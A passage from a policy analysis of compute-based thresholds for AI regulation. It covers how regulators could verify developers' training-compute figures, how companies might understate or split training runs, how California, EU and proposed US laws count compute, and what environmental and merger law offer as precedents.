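The fixed threshold of 10^26 doesn't depend on the leader's figure, but outsiders still can't tell which models are above it. Nesov's first guess put the Opus 4 models at three times California's threshold, and his revised one puts them below it. Kaplan's "most" doesn't establish whether any particular model is above the threshold. A journalist who saw no report on one of these models could not tell whether Anthropic had ignored the law or had no duty to file one.

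### Records from data centres

A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, because it bills for them. It usually doesn't know the utilisation or the number format. If utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the highest estimate of the computation is 1.7 times the lowest. An H100 runs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so not knowing the format either raises that ratio to 3.3. Nesov puts the difference in speed at 4.4 times on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which would raise the ratio to 7.3.

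Billing records can still expose a large lie, but they might miss one large enough to matter. Suppose A's run of 1.2 × 10^27 had 40% utilisation. To keep C covered by the rule, A would have to report at most 9 × 10^26. The same chip-hours would then imply 30% utilisation, which is low but within the normal range. An inspector would need a second check, such as multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens. A would then have to make its false report match two sets of records that different people keep for different reasons.

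The supplier also can't tell from a bill which chip-hours went into the final run and which into failed experiments. If the developer owns its data centres, there is no separate supplier to ask.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies keep a fuller log themselves. Each entry would give the chip-hours a task used, along with details such as the type of chip, the kind of work and the model involved. They designed the log to show how a company divides its compute among activities, but an auditor could also add up the entries for one model. They argue that the basic version would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a slowdown in AI development would create, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. If an auditor could measure A's run as accurately, the line would fall between 1.13 × 10^26 and 1.27 × 10^26, and the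 status of all five developers would be clear. However, the 6% figure rests on argument, and nobody has yet tested the system against a company trying to deceive it.

### Ways to hold a figure back

Companies most often don't disclose the figure. Kaplan writes of the loss curve he published that "labs rarely share this kind of data", and they rarely share training compute either. That is why eight of the models on Epoch AI's list have no compute estimate.

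A law usually discourages silence by assuming the worst about anyone who doesn't answer, but that is harder here. If a leading developer refuses to report the size of the training run that sets the threshold, a cautious regulator will assume the run was small, because a low threshold covers more models. Leading developers often want a low threshold, though, so this assumption would reward their silence. Assuming a large run would remove that benefit, but it could also exempt models that the rule should cover. A fine for not reporting avoids this dilemma.

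Companies can also disclose the information late. Kaplan's statement covered models released over a whole year but did not appear until December. A regulator that took quarterly snapshots and waited for companies to publish would have set several thresholds without that information.

Companies can choose which figures to give, as Anthropic did when it left out its largest run. A company can also report an accurate total that omits some of the computation behind the model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computation the developer used upstream of the final system, to make the accounts harder to game.

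Unreleased models are the hardest for outsiders to notice. Anthropic plotted three of them. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also included an unreleased November model in the curve he published on 22 November. The public learned of these models because the two companies chose to disclose them, and other developers may have unreleased models they haven't mentioned.

All of this conduct is documented, but there is no evidence that any company meant it to influence a legal threshold. A company could still deliberately delay a report past a snapshot date, or leave out a run to keep a rival covered.

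Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. Nesov used one sentence about compute to make new guesses about the size of Anthropic's models, how long it trains them and how efficiently it serves them. A competitor with better information could infer more, and might copy a training strategy that took Anthropic years to find. Detailed records of where and when a run takes place could also help someone trying to steal the model.

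Kaplan describes his disclosure as "responding in kind" to Pachocki's. A company that publishes alone informs its rivals and learns nothing in return. Requiring every leading developer to publish on the same day removes that disadvantage, though it still reveals their information to outsiders.

### METR's redacted assessment

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers.

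That concern is reasonable, because rivals would want evidence of which methods speed up research, and a safety regulator has no interest in spreading it. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement, since other experts can't repeat the analysis and the company under assessment decided what outsiders could see.

The access still made a difference. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so a regulator relying on that report alone would have underestimated it.

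Training compute should be easier to handle than the evidence METR examined. An auditor can inspect the logs privately and publish one number, or only confirm that the company's number is right. The drafter still has to specify who decides what stays secret. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the documents it must publish, but the developer must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. For a reference figure, the regulator should see the full version from the start, because one company's number determines the duties of the others.

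### Keeping the leader's figure confidential

Confidential reporting doesn't fully protect the leader if the regulator publishes the line. Anyone who sees that the line is 1.2 × 10^26 and k = 1 can multiply by ten to learn that the largest run took 1.2 × 10^27. If the line rises at the April snapshot, rivals also learn that someone finished a larger run in the first quarter, perhaps months before its release.

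A line measured from the second-largest developer reveals B's compute instead of A's. With a floor, the line is the smaller of the floor and a tenth of the reference run, so it hides the run's size once that tenth exceeds the floor. If the floor is 5 × 10^25, the published line stays there for any larger run, and rivals learn only that the run's compute was at least 5 × 10^26.

To hide part of the figure, the regulator could round the line down to the nearest 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten. The line of 1.2 × 10^26 would become 10^26, and rivals would learn only that A's run took between 1 and 2 × 10^27. Rounding down also errs towards covering more models. But a small lie near a rounding step can lower the line a lot. A must understate its run by 25% to keep C covered under an exact line. If the line is rounded, A can report just under 10^27, an understatement of about 17%, and the line falls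 to 5 × 10^25, which keeps both C and D covered.

Delaying the release of A's figure makes it less useful to competitors, but it also widens the band, as a longer gap between snapshots does. If the frontier grows 4.6-fold a year, a six-month delay turns a nominal tenth of the frontier into about a twenty-first.

The regulator could keep the line secret and privately tell each developer whether a planned run falls inside the band. But a developer that knows the line is between 10^25 and 10^27 could narrow the range to about 15% by asking about five well-chosen run sizes, which reveals the leader's compute just as precisely. The regulator could prevent most of this by answering only about runs for which the developer has already booked chips. But a secret line makes it hard for anyone to check that the regulator treats developers alike, so rounding is probably the better compromise for a line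 that developers must obey.

### Making a false report costly

A penalty deters misreporting only if it is large compared with the gain. In the earlier example, understating gained A $12 million and cost it $5 million, for a net gain of $7 million before any penalty. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. A penalty of that size would not deter A even if the regulator were certain to catch the lie.

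The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Providers of general-purpose models must document their training compute and give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission can fine a provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, and a 2.4% chance of paying it would outweigh A's $7 million.

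Employees can raise the chance that a false compute figure is detected. A large training run involves engineers, accountants and data-centre staff, many of whom would notice if the official figure were a quarter too low. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or violations, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. A law with a compute band should explicitly extend that protection to reports of false compute figures, since an employee might not recognise them as a safety matter.

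### Independent verification in California

According to the same analysis, SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them as one of several changes meant to address opposition to the bill.

Much therefore depends on how the state implements the law. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 guide to implementation written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Ziosi and twelve co-authors led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a bargain. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The report counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the system for years. It also concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

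A reference figure based on a leading developer's report of its own compute deserves less trust than safety tests a company designs for itself. The company has some interest in its tests working, but the developer has no similar interest in the legal threshold being set correctly, so its figure needs more verification.

Independent verifiers may also be hard to find, because few people can audit a training run and the companies they might audit are eager to hire them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has joined Anthropic, another has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. None of this suggests that their advice was biased. A drafter could require a waiting period before an auditor who has seen one developer's figures may work for another.

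California has begun to regulate AI auditing. The state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) notes that the governor signed a law in September to certify independent verification organisations and set standards of independence, transparency and integrity for AI auditors. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in November.

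According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1, a bill of 7 December, would go further by placing evaluators inside companies and lowering the compute threshold to 10^25. Evaluators who work inside a company for months can watch a training run grow, so they don't have to reconstruct it as an auditor who arrives afterwards would. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to admit evaluators from several organisations voluntarily. They would have access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams and would monitor figures such as its allocation of compute. A voluntary arrangement can test the method, but a frontier-relative rule also needs figures from developers that would never agree to take part voluntarily.

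### The proposed monthly reports

On the same day, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27. His *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents the bill as a way to make safety keep pace with innovation through greater transparency, accountability and safeguards. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would also cap the compute used to build more capable systems. It is still a proposal, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, as White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

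The bill appears to use a relative test. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes it as targeting the five fastest-moving laboratories, with caps that the state's emergency services office would adjust every quarter. To identify the top five, the state would need comparable figures from at least six developers, and those near fifth place would have a reason to appear slow.

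The monthly reports alone would not give a regulator the reference figure, because they show shares of compute rather than the size of a run. Suppose A's chips can perform 2 × 10^27 FLOP a month and A reports that 30% went to research and development. Over a 100-day run, that share comes to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The regulator would know that A's largest run used no more than this, but not that it used only 1.2 × 10^27.

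Adding an entry for the operations used so far in the developer's largest current run would fix this. The regulator could keep that entry confidential and publish the rest. A 100-day run would appear in three or four successive reports, so a developer that wanted to understate the total would have to start lying early and keep its figures consistent. Frequent reports also make it harder to adjust the numbers for a single date, as some banks do with their year-end balance sheets.

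## Deciding what counts as one training run

A monthly entry for the largest current run helps only if everyone agrees where that run starts and ends. A developer can often defend several different start and end points. Under a frontier-relative rule, its choice can change its rivals' duties as well as its own.

### How developers build a model

Pretraining usually starts from random weights. The developer may then continue training on selected material, such as code or scientific papers. A shorter stage of this kind, aimed at particular skills or behaviour, is called fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts also uses compute.

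Developers often use other models to make a new one. They can train it on synthetic data, which is material generated by AI. In distillation, they train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Merging combines the weights of several trained models, for example by averaging them. Averaging takes almost no computation, but the merged model draws on all the training behind each original.

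Nothing in the training process marks where one run ends and the next begins. Developers regularly save copies of the weights so they can resume training after a hardware failure, and resuming after a year takes the same steps as resuming after a minute. They may also change the training data partway through, or release one saved copy while they continue training another.

One pretrained model can also lead to several products. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 10^27 FLOP, then uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to turn one copy into a coding model and the same amount to turn another into a chatbot. The whole project took 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, each finished model took 1.2 × 10^27, including pretraining, and the largest stage took 10^27. The developer could call any of these figures the size of its run.

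A law about models works best if it counts the computation behind each finished model, because a model's abilities come from everything that shaped its weights. A training run is then all the computation that adjusted the model's weights, from their random starting values to the finished model, regardless of pauses or changes of data. If two models share a base model, the computation used to train the base counts toward both. The drafter must still decide whether to include computation that didn't adjust the model's own weights, such as that used to generate synthetic data or train a teacher model.

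### Two effects of splitting a run

A law could instead measure each stage separately. Before A's new run, the line is 6 × 10^25 and the rule covers C's model, at 9 × 10^25. C could have avoided the rule and still produced an equally capable model by stopping halfway, saving the weights and recording the rest as a new run. It would then have had two runs of 4.5 × 10^25, both below the line.

When the leader splits a run, this also keeps the line lower for everyone else. If A records its 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP as one run, the line rises to 1.2 × 10^26 and the rule no longer covers C. Recording it as two runs of 6 × 10^26 leaves the line at 6 × 10^25, so C stays covered. A stays covered too, because its previous model keeps the line at 6 × 10^25 and A would have to divide the new run into more than 20 equal parts to get each part below that.

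Splitting a training run is safer for A than lying. In the earlier example where compliance for A's own smaller model cost $9 million, only the expected penalty made a false report unprofitable. If the law allows the split, A faces no penalty and comes out $3 million ahead.

Adding all the stages together prevents this but lets A exaggerate the total. A could start its new run from the weights of its old 6 × 10^26 model instead of from random values. The total would then be 1.8 × 10^27 and the line 1.8 × 10^26, even if the old weights had helped very little. A smaller model from A, at 1.5 × 10^26, would be exempt, and A would have reported nothing false. A drafter could let the regulator leave earlier training out of the reference figure if tests show that it added little. The developer should not make this choice, because it could leave out half of a genuine run to lower the line.

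### What California and the FRONTIER Act add up

Under the definitions in California's SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A base model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and then given 4 × 10^25 more therefore counts as 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the state's threshold.

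*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that a developer with a model just below a threshold could keep training it on general data instead of starting a larger model from scratch. The 2023 American executive order did not specify whether the extra training counted toward the threshold.

They did not want to count all fine-tuning, however, because most of it is small and only adapts a model to a use. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining. They proposed counting it only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one stage or in total. They reached that figure from published research on how a model's loss falls as compute grows. The loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they looked for the extra compute that would reduce it by 2%:

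0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%.

The proposal would spare regulators many trivial cases, but loss is a poor measure of what the later stages add, as the Claude Sonnet scores showed. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a method that drastically improved a model's performance on practical tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. California's simpler approach of counting everything seems better for a developer's own models, because a small addition changes a model's status only if the model is already close to the threshold.

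SB 53 may not cover companies that split a model's training with an affiliate. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold of more than 10^26 operations. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues the training with 5 × 10^25. The finished model is above the threshold, but neither company has used that much compute itself. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue to decide who is a *large* frontier developer but does not mention their compute. A court might treat the group as one developer, but the statute should make this explicit by counting affiliates' compute as well.

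The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, copies California's counting clause but replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification". Elsewhere, the bill defines that term as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, which may require no training. The definition also applies only to a model that is already a frontier model, whereas the counting clause is used to determine whether a model has become one. The clause names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a developer could argue that a long second stage of pretraining is neither. The drafters could fix this by writing "any further training".

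### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run. They count any later work on the model, by the provider or on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model. A company therefore cannot restart the count by renaming a later version or hiring a contractor to finish the training.

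The general rule for the systemic-risk class is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. When a developer merges models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce them counts too.

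The Commission leaves out several other costs:

- synthetic data that anyone can access
- safety tests and other evaluations
- failed experiments and research that helped only by teaching the staff something
- the training of a teacher model for distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning

Most of these exclusions are sensible, because a developer could otherwise argue about which experiment led to which model. But a developer could abuse the one for public data by publishing its synthetic data shortly before training and then leaving the cost of generating it out of the total. Few leading companies would give their rivals such valuable data just to reduce their paperwork, but a law could prevent this by counting the cost of any data that the developer generated itself.

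Providers may use any estimation method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. This margin is too loose for a reference run, though it makes sense for an estimate made before training and rarely matters for a model far above a fixed threshold. If A's true figure is 1.2 × 10^27, A could report anything from about 9.2 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^27 and stay within the margin. Reporting the highest figure would exempt A's smaller model of 1.5 × 10^26. A frontier-relative law should require a final, more precise count after the run ends.

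The guidelines do not bind companies or the EU's Court of Justice, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The AI Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Digital Omnibus had amended the Act a week earlier, but none of the amendments listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects how compute is counted. The Commission issued the guidelines on 18 July 2025, but the Mayer Brown update gives two different 2026 dates for them, so a drafter should check for a revised version before copying them.

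### When someone else modifies the model

If a rule counted all the compute used to produce a set of weights, many small users would become responsible for very large models. Someone who adapts a large model on a few rented chips would have the original developer's compute counted as theirs, though they added very little. Pistillo and Villalobos noted at the end of 2024 that Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

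The Commission therefore has a separate test for companies that modify another provider's model. As a guide, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission chose a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If the original is in the systemic-risk class, so is the modified version, and the new provider must notify the Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the new provider's documentation only has to cover the changes and the new training data.

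This test never applies to the original provider, whose later training always counts as part of the same model. Other companies can also add a lot of compute without meeting it. A third of the compute used to train A's new model is 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than B used for its whole model. If "the original model" means A's, three companies could each add 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP in turn, nearly doubling the compute behind the model, and none of them would meet the test.

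A modifier that does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it must use a much lower limit, which for a model in the systemic-risk class is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company building on A's model could then do only 1/120 as much training before becoming a provider as it could if it knew A's compute. By not disclosing its compute, A would again add to other companies' duties.

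SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount instead. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it would have covered a modified version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A fixed amount doesn't depend on a secret figure, and for very large models it is much stricter than a third. A drafter could combine the two by making a modifier responsible once it passes the lower limit.

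### Distilled models

Distillation can produce a capable model with little compute beyond what was used to train its teacher model. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which the best distilled models performed as well as ordinary models trained with 2.5 times as much compute. In another case, researchers distilled a model using a fiftieth of its teacher's compute, though the distilled model was not necessarily as good.

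New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models explicitly, but the March 2026 amendments removed them in favour of California's wording, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. That wording does not mention teacher models, so a student model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is below California's threshold even if training its teacher took 10^27.

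The European position is less clear. The teacher's training compute does not count towards the student's total, but compute used to generate private training data with the teacher does. However, the Commission's guidelines list distillation among the ways a provider may develop a model, and they treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that a smaller variant of a general-purpose model is still a general-purpose model. That reading makes sense for a compressed copy, but it is harder to apply to a student with different weights and its own pretraining run. The exclusion of the teacher's compute also suggests that the Commission did not intend every student to inherit its teacher's classification.

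*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the AI Act may apply to models that companies never release. The guidelines give the example of a model used in internal processes that are essential to providing a product to others. A developer might therefore still have duties for a teacher it keeps in-house, but those duties would not make customers' use of the student any safer.

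Counting all the teacher's compute would treat a tiny student of A's model as one of the largest models in the world, and would be unworkable when the teacher belongs to a competitor that keeps its figures secret. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for up to a tenfold reduction in compute, so a student trained with 10^25 FLOP could count as 10^26. A tenfold multiplier is easy to apply but will be wrong for most students. The capability test suggested earlier for efficient developers is a better fit, because it covers only students that perform like their teachers.

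### Compute spent on answers

Neither California nor the EU counts the compute that reasoning models use to answer customers' questions after release. Caputo thinks the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be "stretched quite far" to cover this source of ability.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute to generate answers can, within limits, replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. If so, E's model, trained with 2 × 10^25, could sometimes match one trained with 2 × 10^27, which is more compute than A's model used. They caution that such estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

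Pistillo and Villalobos want thresholds to take into account the compute a model uses to answer questions, but adding it to the model's total would not work well. The same model can answer one question in a second and work on another for days, and its total would grow as people used it more. The drafter could instead have evaluators test each model at the highest setting its developer can run, and use the result in the capability test. A high cost per answer gives limited protection, because someone who wants help with a single dangerous task needs only a few answers.

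### Combining projects under the Clean Air Act

American air-pollution law has dealt with splitting for decades. Its New Source Review programme requires plants to get a permit before making changes that would raise their emissions significantly. Suppose the permit threshold is 40 tons a year and a plant makes three changes that each add 15 tons. None of them needs a permit on its own, but they need one if they are counted together, because they add 45 tons. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used a policy called aggregation to prevent this kind of splitting, as the Troutman Energy Report explains.

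The EPA treats changes to a plant as one project if they are "substantially related", either technically or economically. Under the policy quoted in Trihydro's *EPA Clarifies Permitting Process for Projects Under New Source Review* (2018), it does not combine two changes just because they happen close together in time or because both serve the plant's basic purpose. It presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate, but evidence can overturn that presumption.

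The test does not require proof of a dishonest motive, but it is still hard to apply. Williams Mullen's *EPA Takes Final Action on Project Aggregation Policy Under Clean Air Act* notes that the EPA considers a bright line impossible because each case depends on its facts. The agency adopted this reading of its rules in 2009, suspended it in 2010 and revived it in 2018 without changing their text, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes 2009 NSR Aggregation Action*.

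AI law can use a clearer technical test, which is whether a model started from an earlier model's weights. Saved copies and training logs can show this. If it did, the time between the two models should not matter. A three-year presumption would be especially unsuitable because the largest training run would grow about 97-fold in that time at Epoch AI's projected rate.

The economic part of the test would help where models share no weights. Suppose a company trains three specialist models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each and sells them as one product that routes each question to the right model. A regulator could treat them as one model of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP if the company planned and trained them to work together. The regulator should not combine two products merely because one company makes both, just as the EPA does not combine changes merely because they serve the same plant.

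The EPA's policy would not stop a developer from exaggerating the size of a training run by counting separate runs as one. As Mondaq's *EPA Re-Finalizes Clarification on When Two Projects Must Become One* points out, the policy covers only when to combine activities, not when to separate them. A frontier-relative rule must cover both, because some developers gain from a higher threshold.

### The merger rule against avoidance

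American merger law uses a purpose test instead. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government of acquisitions above a certain size and wait before completing them. Under Rule 801.90, the authorities must disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" this obligation and apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

The Federal Trade Commission used the rule against a deal between Canon and Toshiba in 2016. Toshiba wanted to be paid for its medical business before its financial year ended, which left too little time for the normal review. According to the FTC, a company created for the deal bought all the voting shares for $900, while Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and options on the rest. Neither purchase formally required a notification, but Canon had in effect bought the business and Toshiba had been paid in full.

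FTC staff use a "but for" test to determine whether the companies would have chosen the same structure if they had not had to file and wait. Toshiba had an understandable reason to hurry, but that did not help because the benefit came from delaying the filing. A structure chosen for an unrelated tax saving would be acceptable, even if it also avoided a filing.

A company may, however, deliberately stay below the threshold. Someone who buys shares worth slightly less than the limit breaks no rule, because the purchase really is that small. In the same way, a developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations has stayed below a threshold of 10^26 by building a smaller model, not by a trick. If it later continues training from those weights, all the operations should count toward the threshold.

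Purpose is hard to prove, because a developer that divides a run can say it wanted to test the model halfway, change the data or wait for new chips, and any of these could be true. Investigators would need internal messages or planning documents to show that avoiding the legal line was the real reason. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's review, describes enforcement of the merger rule as sporadic and limited to fairly clear cases. The companies in the cases it describes settled, so courts have had little chance to explain the limits.

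Enforcement is also slow. The government sued Canon and Toshiba in June 2019, more than three years after the deal, and each paid $2.5 million. A threshold that moves every quarter would have moved about 13 times in that time.

In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of the chip company Groq and hired many of its key employees. Neither step requires a merger filing, and two senators have suggested that the deal was structured to avoid one. HSF Kramer argues that the rule against avoidance should not apply, because the arrangement was real and hid nothing. Distillation raises a similar problem. It gives a developer much of the benefit of a large training run, but the compute count mostly leaves it out. A general rule against avoidance may not cover a genuine alternative like this, so a drafter who wants to cover distilled models should say so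 expressly.

Copying Rule 801.90 word for word would also miss the most important kind of splitting. The rule covers attempts to avoid one's own obligation. When A divides its run to lower the line, A still has all its duties, and the aim is to keep C under the rule. The anti-avoidance rule must therefore mention the reference run. A drafter could combine a technical test with a rule on purpose:

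> A model's training compute includes all computation used to train its weights and any earlier weights from which they were developed, regardless of who carried it out or how much time passed between stages. The regulator shall disregard any arrangement made mainly to change which models this law covers, including by changing the reference run.

The first sentence would cover ordinary cases, whatever the motive. The second would cover unusual arrangements, where the regulator would have to prove purpose. A separate clause would specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for it.

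### One model counted under two laws

Suppose C builds a new model using training data generated by its older model, which took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. C pretrains the new model, continues training it on scientific texts, and applies reinforcement learning. It also trains a second version from the same base and merges the two.

| Stage | FLOP | California | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
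| Continued training | 1.5 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Extra training of the second version | 0.6 × 10^25 | Probably counts as a material modification | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data | 2.5 × 10^25 | Unclear | Counts |
| Training the older model | 9.0 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Excluded as a teacher |
| Training a model to score answers | 0.1 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Excluded |
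| Failed experiments and safety tests | 1.2 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The first three rows add up to 9.5 × 10^25, just below California's threshold of 10^26. Including the second version brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26, which would mean C has trained a frontier model. If generating synthetic data also counts as part of training, the total is 1.26 × 10^26. C's status could depend on whether merging in a second version is a "material modification".

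In the EU, the total is 1.26 × 10^26, which C would report as 1.3 × 10^26. Pretraining alone is six times the threshold of 10^25, so the details do not change the outcome. C knew when it planned the run that it would exceed the threshold, so it should have notified the Commission before training started.

With a band of one order of magnitude and the line at 1.2 × 10^26, C's model would be inside the band on the European count and outside it on the narrowest Californian count. But A's reference run must be counted the same way. If A's figure of 1.2 × 10^27 left out synthetic data and merged versions, and including them would add a third, as it does for C, the line rises to 1.6 × 10^26 and C's model is outside on either count.

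C then distils the new model into a small one for phones, using 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train it and 2 × 10^24 to generate the teacher's private outputs. The total of 9 × 10^24 is below both fixed thresholds, and California has no other test that would cover the small model. In the EU, it could still count as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission treated it as a version of its teacher.

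## Emission and efficiency rules set by the best performers

Even if a law's count of operations is accurate, leading developers still decide how large their training runs will be. Environmental regulators in America, Japan and Europe have faced a similar problem for decades, because they have based limits on the cleanest plants or the most efficient products. In one European case, carmakers' own test results set the starting point for their future limits, and those results were suspiciously high.

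### The cleanest 12 per cent

Section 112 of the American Clean Air Act limits hazardous pollutants, such as mercury and chromium compounds, from industrial plants. Since 1990 it has required the EPA to start from what the best plants already achieve. The text in the U.S. Code (2014) sets two minimum standards for each category of plant:

existing plants: average emission level of the best-performing 12% for which the EPA has data

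new plants: emission level of the best-controlled similar plant

Air-pollution lawyers call these minimums "MACT floors", after "maximum achievable control technology". The EPA can't consider cost when it sets them. It must then ask whether a stricter limit is achievable, taking cost into account.

Suppose a category has 50 plants and the six cleanest emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 units of a pollutant. The standard for existing plants is the average of those six, 4, and the standard for new plants is the cleanest plant's level, 2. If the cleanest plant had chosen to emit 5 instead, the standard for existing plants would be 4.5, or 12.5% looser, and the standard for new plants would be 3, or 50% looser.

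In a category with fewer than 30 plants, the EPA averages the best five. Congress evidently did not want the average to rest on two or three plants.

The Act's 12% calculation also excludes plants that have only recently reached the lowest achievable emission rate, a very strict benchmark from another part of the Act. A plant is excluded if it first reached that rate after the later of two dates: 18 months before the EPA proposes the standard and 30 months before it issues the final rule. A company can therefore install the best equipment at one plant without immediately tightening the standard for its others.

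Copying this exclusion into AI law would be a mistake. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, a reference that ignores the latest 18 months would be about a tenth of the frontier, and a threshold set at a tenth of that reference would be about a hundredth of the frontier.

### Disputes over who is in the group

Industry has mostly fought these standards by arguing about which plants the EPA should count. Challenges go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

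In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit threw out the EPA's emission standards for brick and ceramics kilns. The EPA had proposed a standard for large existing brick kilns based on the most effective pollution controls in use. Brick makers objected that many kilns could not install them, in some cases because they had no sewer access for the wastewater. The EPA then left kilns with those controls out of its ranking and based the standard on the second-best technology. The court held that the agency could not redefine "best performing" to mean plants whose results all others could match.

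The EPA also argued that some kilns had low emissions only because they happened to be near cleaner clay. The court answered that, under the Act, the emission level a plant achieved counts whether or not its operator meant to achieve it.

Judge Stephen Williams agreed with the result but pointed out that a limit the best plants have achieved may be impossibly expensive for others, even though the Act is written as if "achieved" were the easier test to meet. He suggested that the EPA could solve this problem by dividing plants into reasonable subcategories.

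Subcategories, however, created a new way to leave top performers out of the calculation. The EPA sorted industrial boilers by fuel and admitted a boiler to some groups if that fuel made up as little as 10% of what it burned. But to set the standard for existing boilers, it considered only those for which the fuel made up at least 90%, and for new boilers it required 100%. Several of the cleanest boilers therefore belonged to a group without affecting its standard. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in *American Forest and Paper Assn v. EPA* (2016) because the Act requires subcategories to "take the bitter with the sweet".

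A frontier-relative AI law could run into the same dispute. A drafter may have good reasons to base the reference point on released models only while applying the law to unreleased ones too, but the drafter has to write that into the statute. If the statute refers only to "the most advanced models", a regulator that excludes some of them from the reference point risks a lawsuit from any developer the exclusion hurts.

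The boiler case also settled whether the EPA could pick the best performers separately for each pollutant. The EPA had done so because a boiler that is among the best at controlling mercury may be among the worst at controlling carbon monoxide. Industry objected that the combined standards described an imaginary plant. The objection had some force, since of 28 small incinerators in remote places, only two met every standard for existing units and none met every standard for new ones.

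The court still sided with the EPA. Choosing the best plant overall by adding up each plant's emissions would make some limits strict and others lax for no good reason. Ranking plants by the danger of what they emit would need a scale that Congress had not provided.

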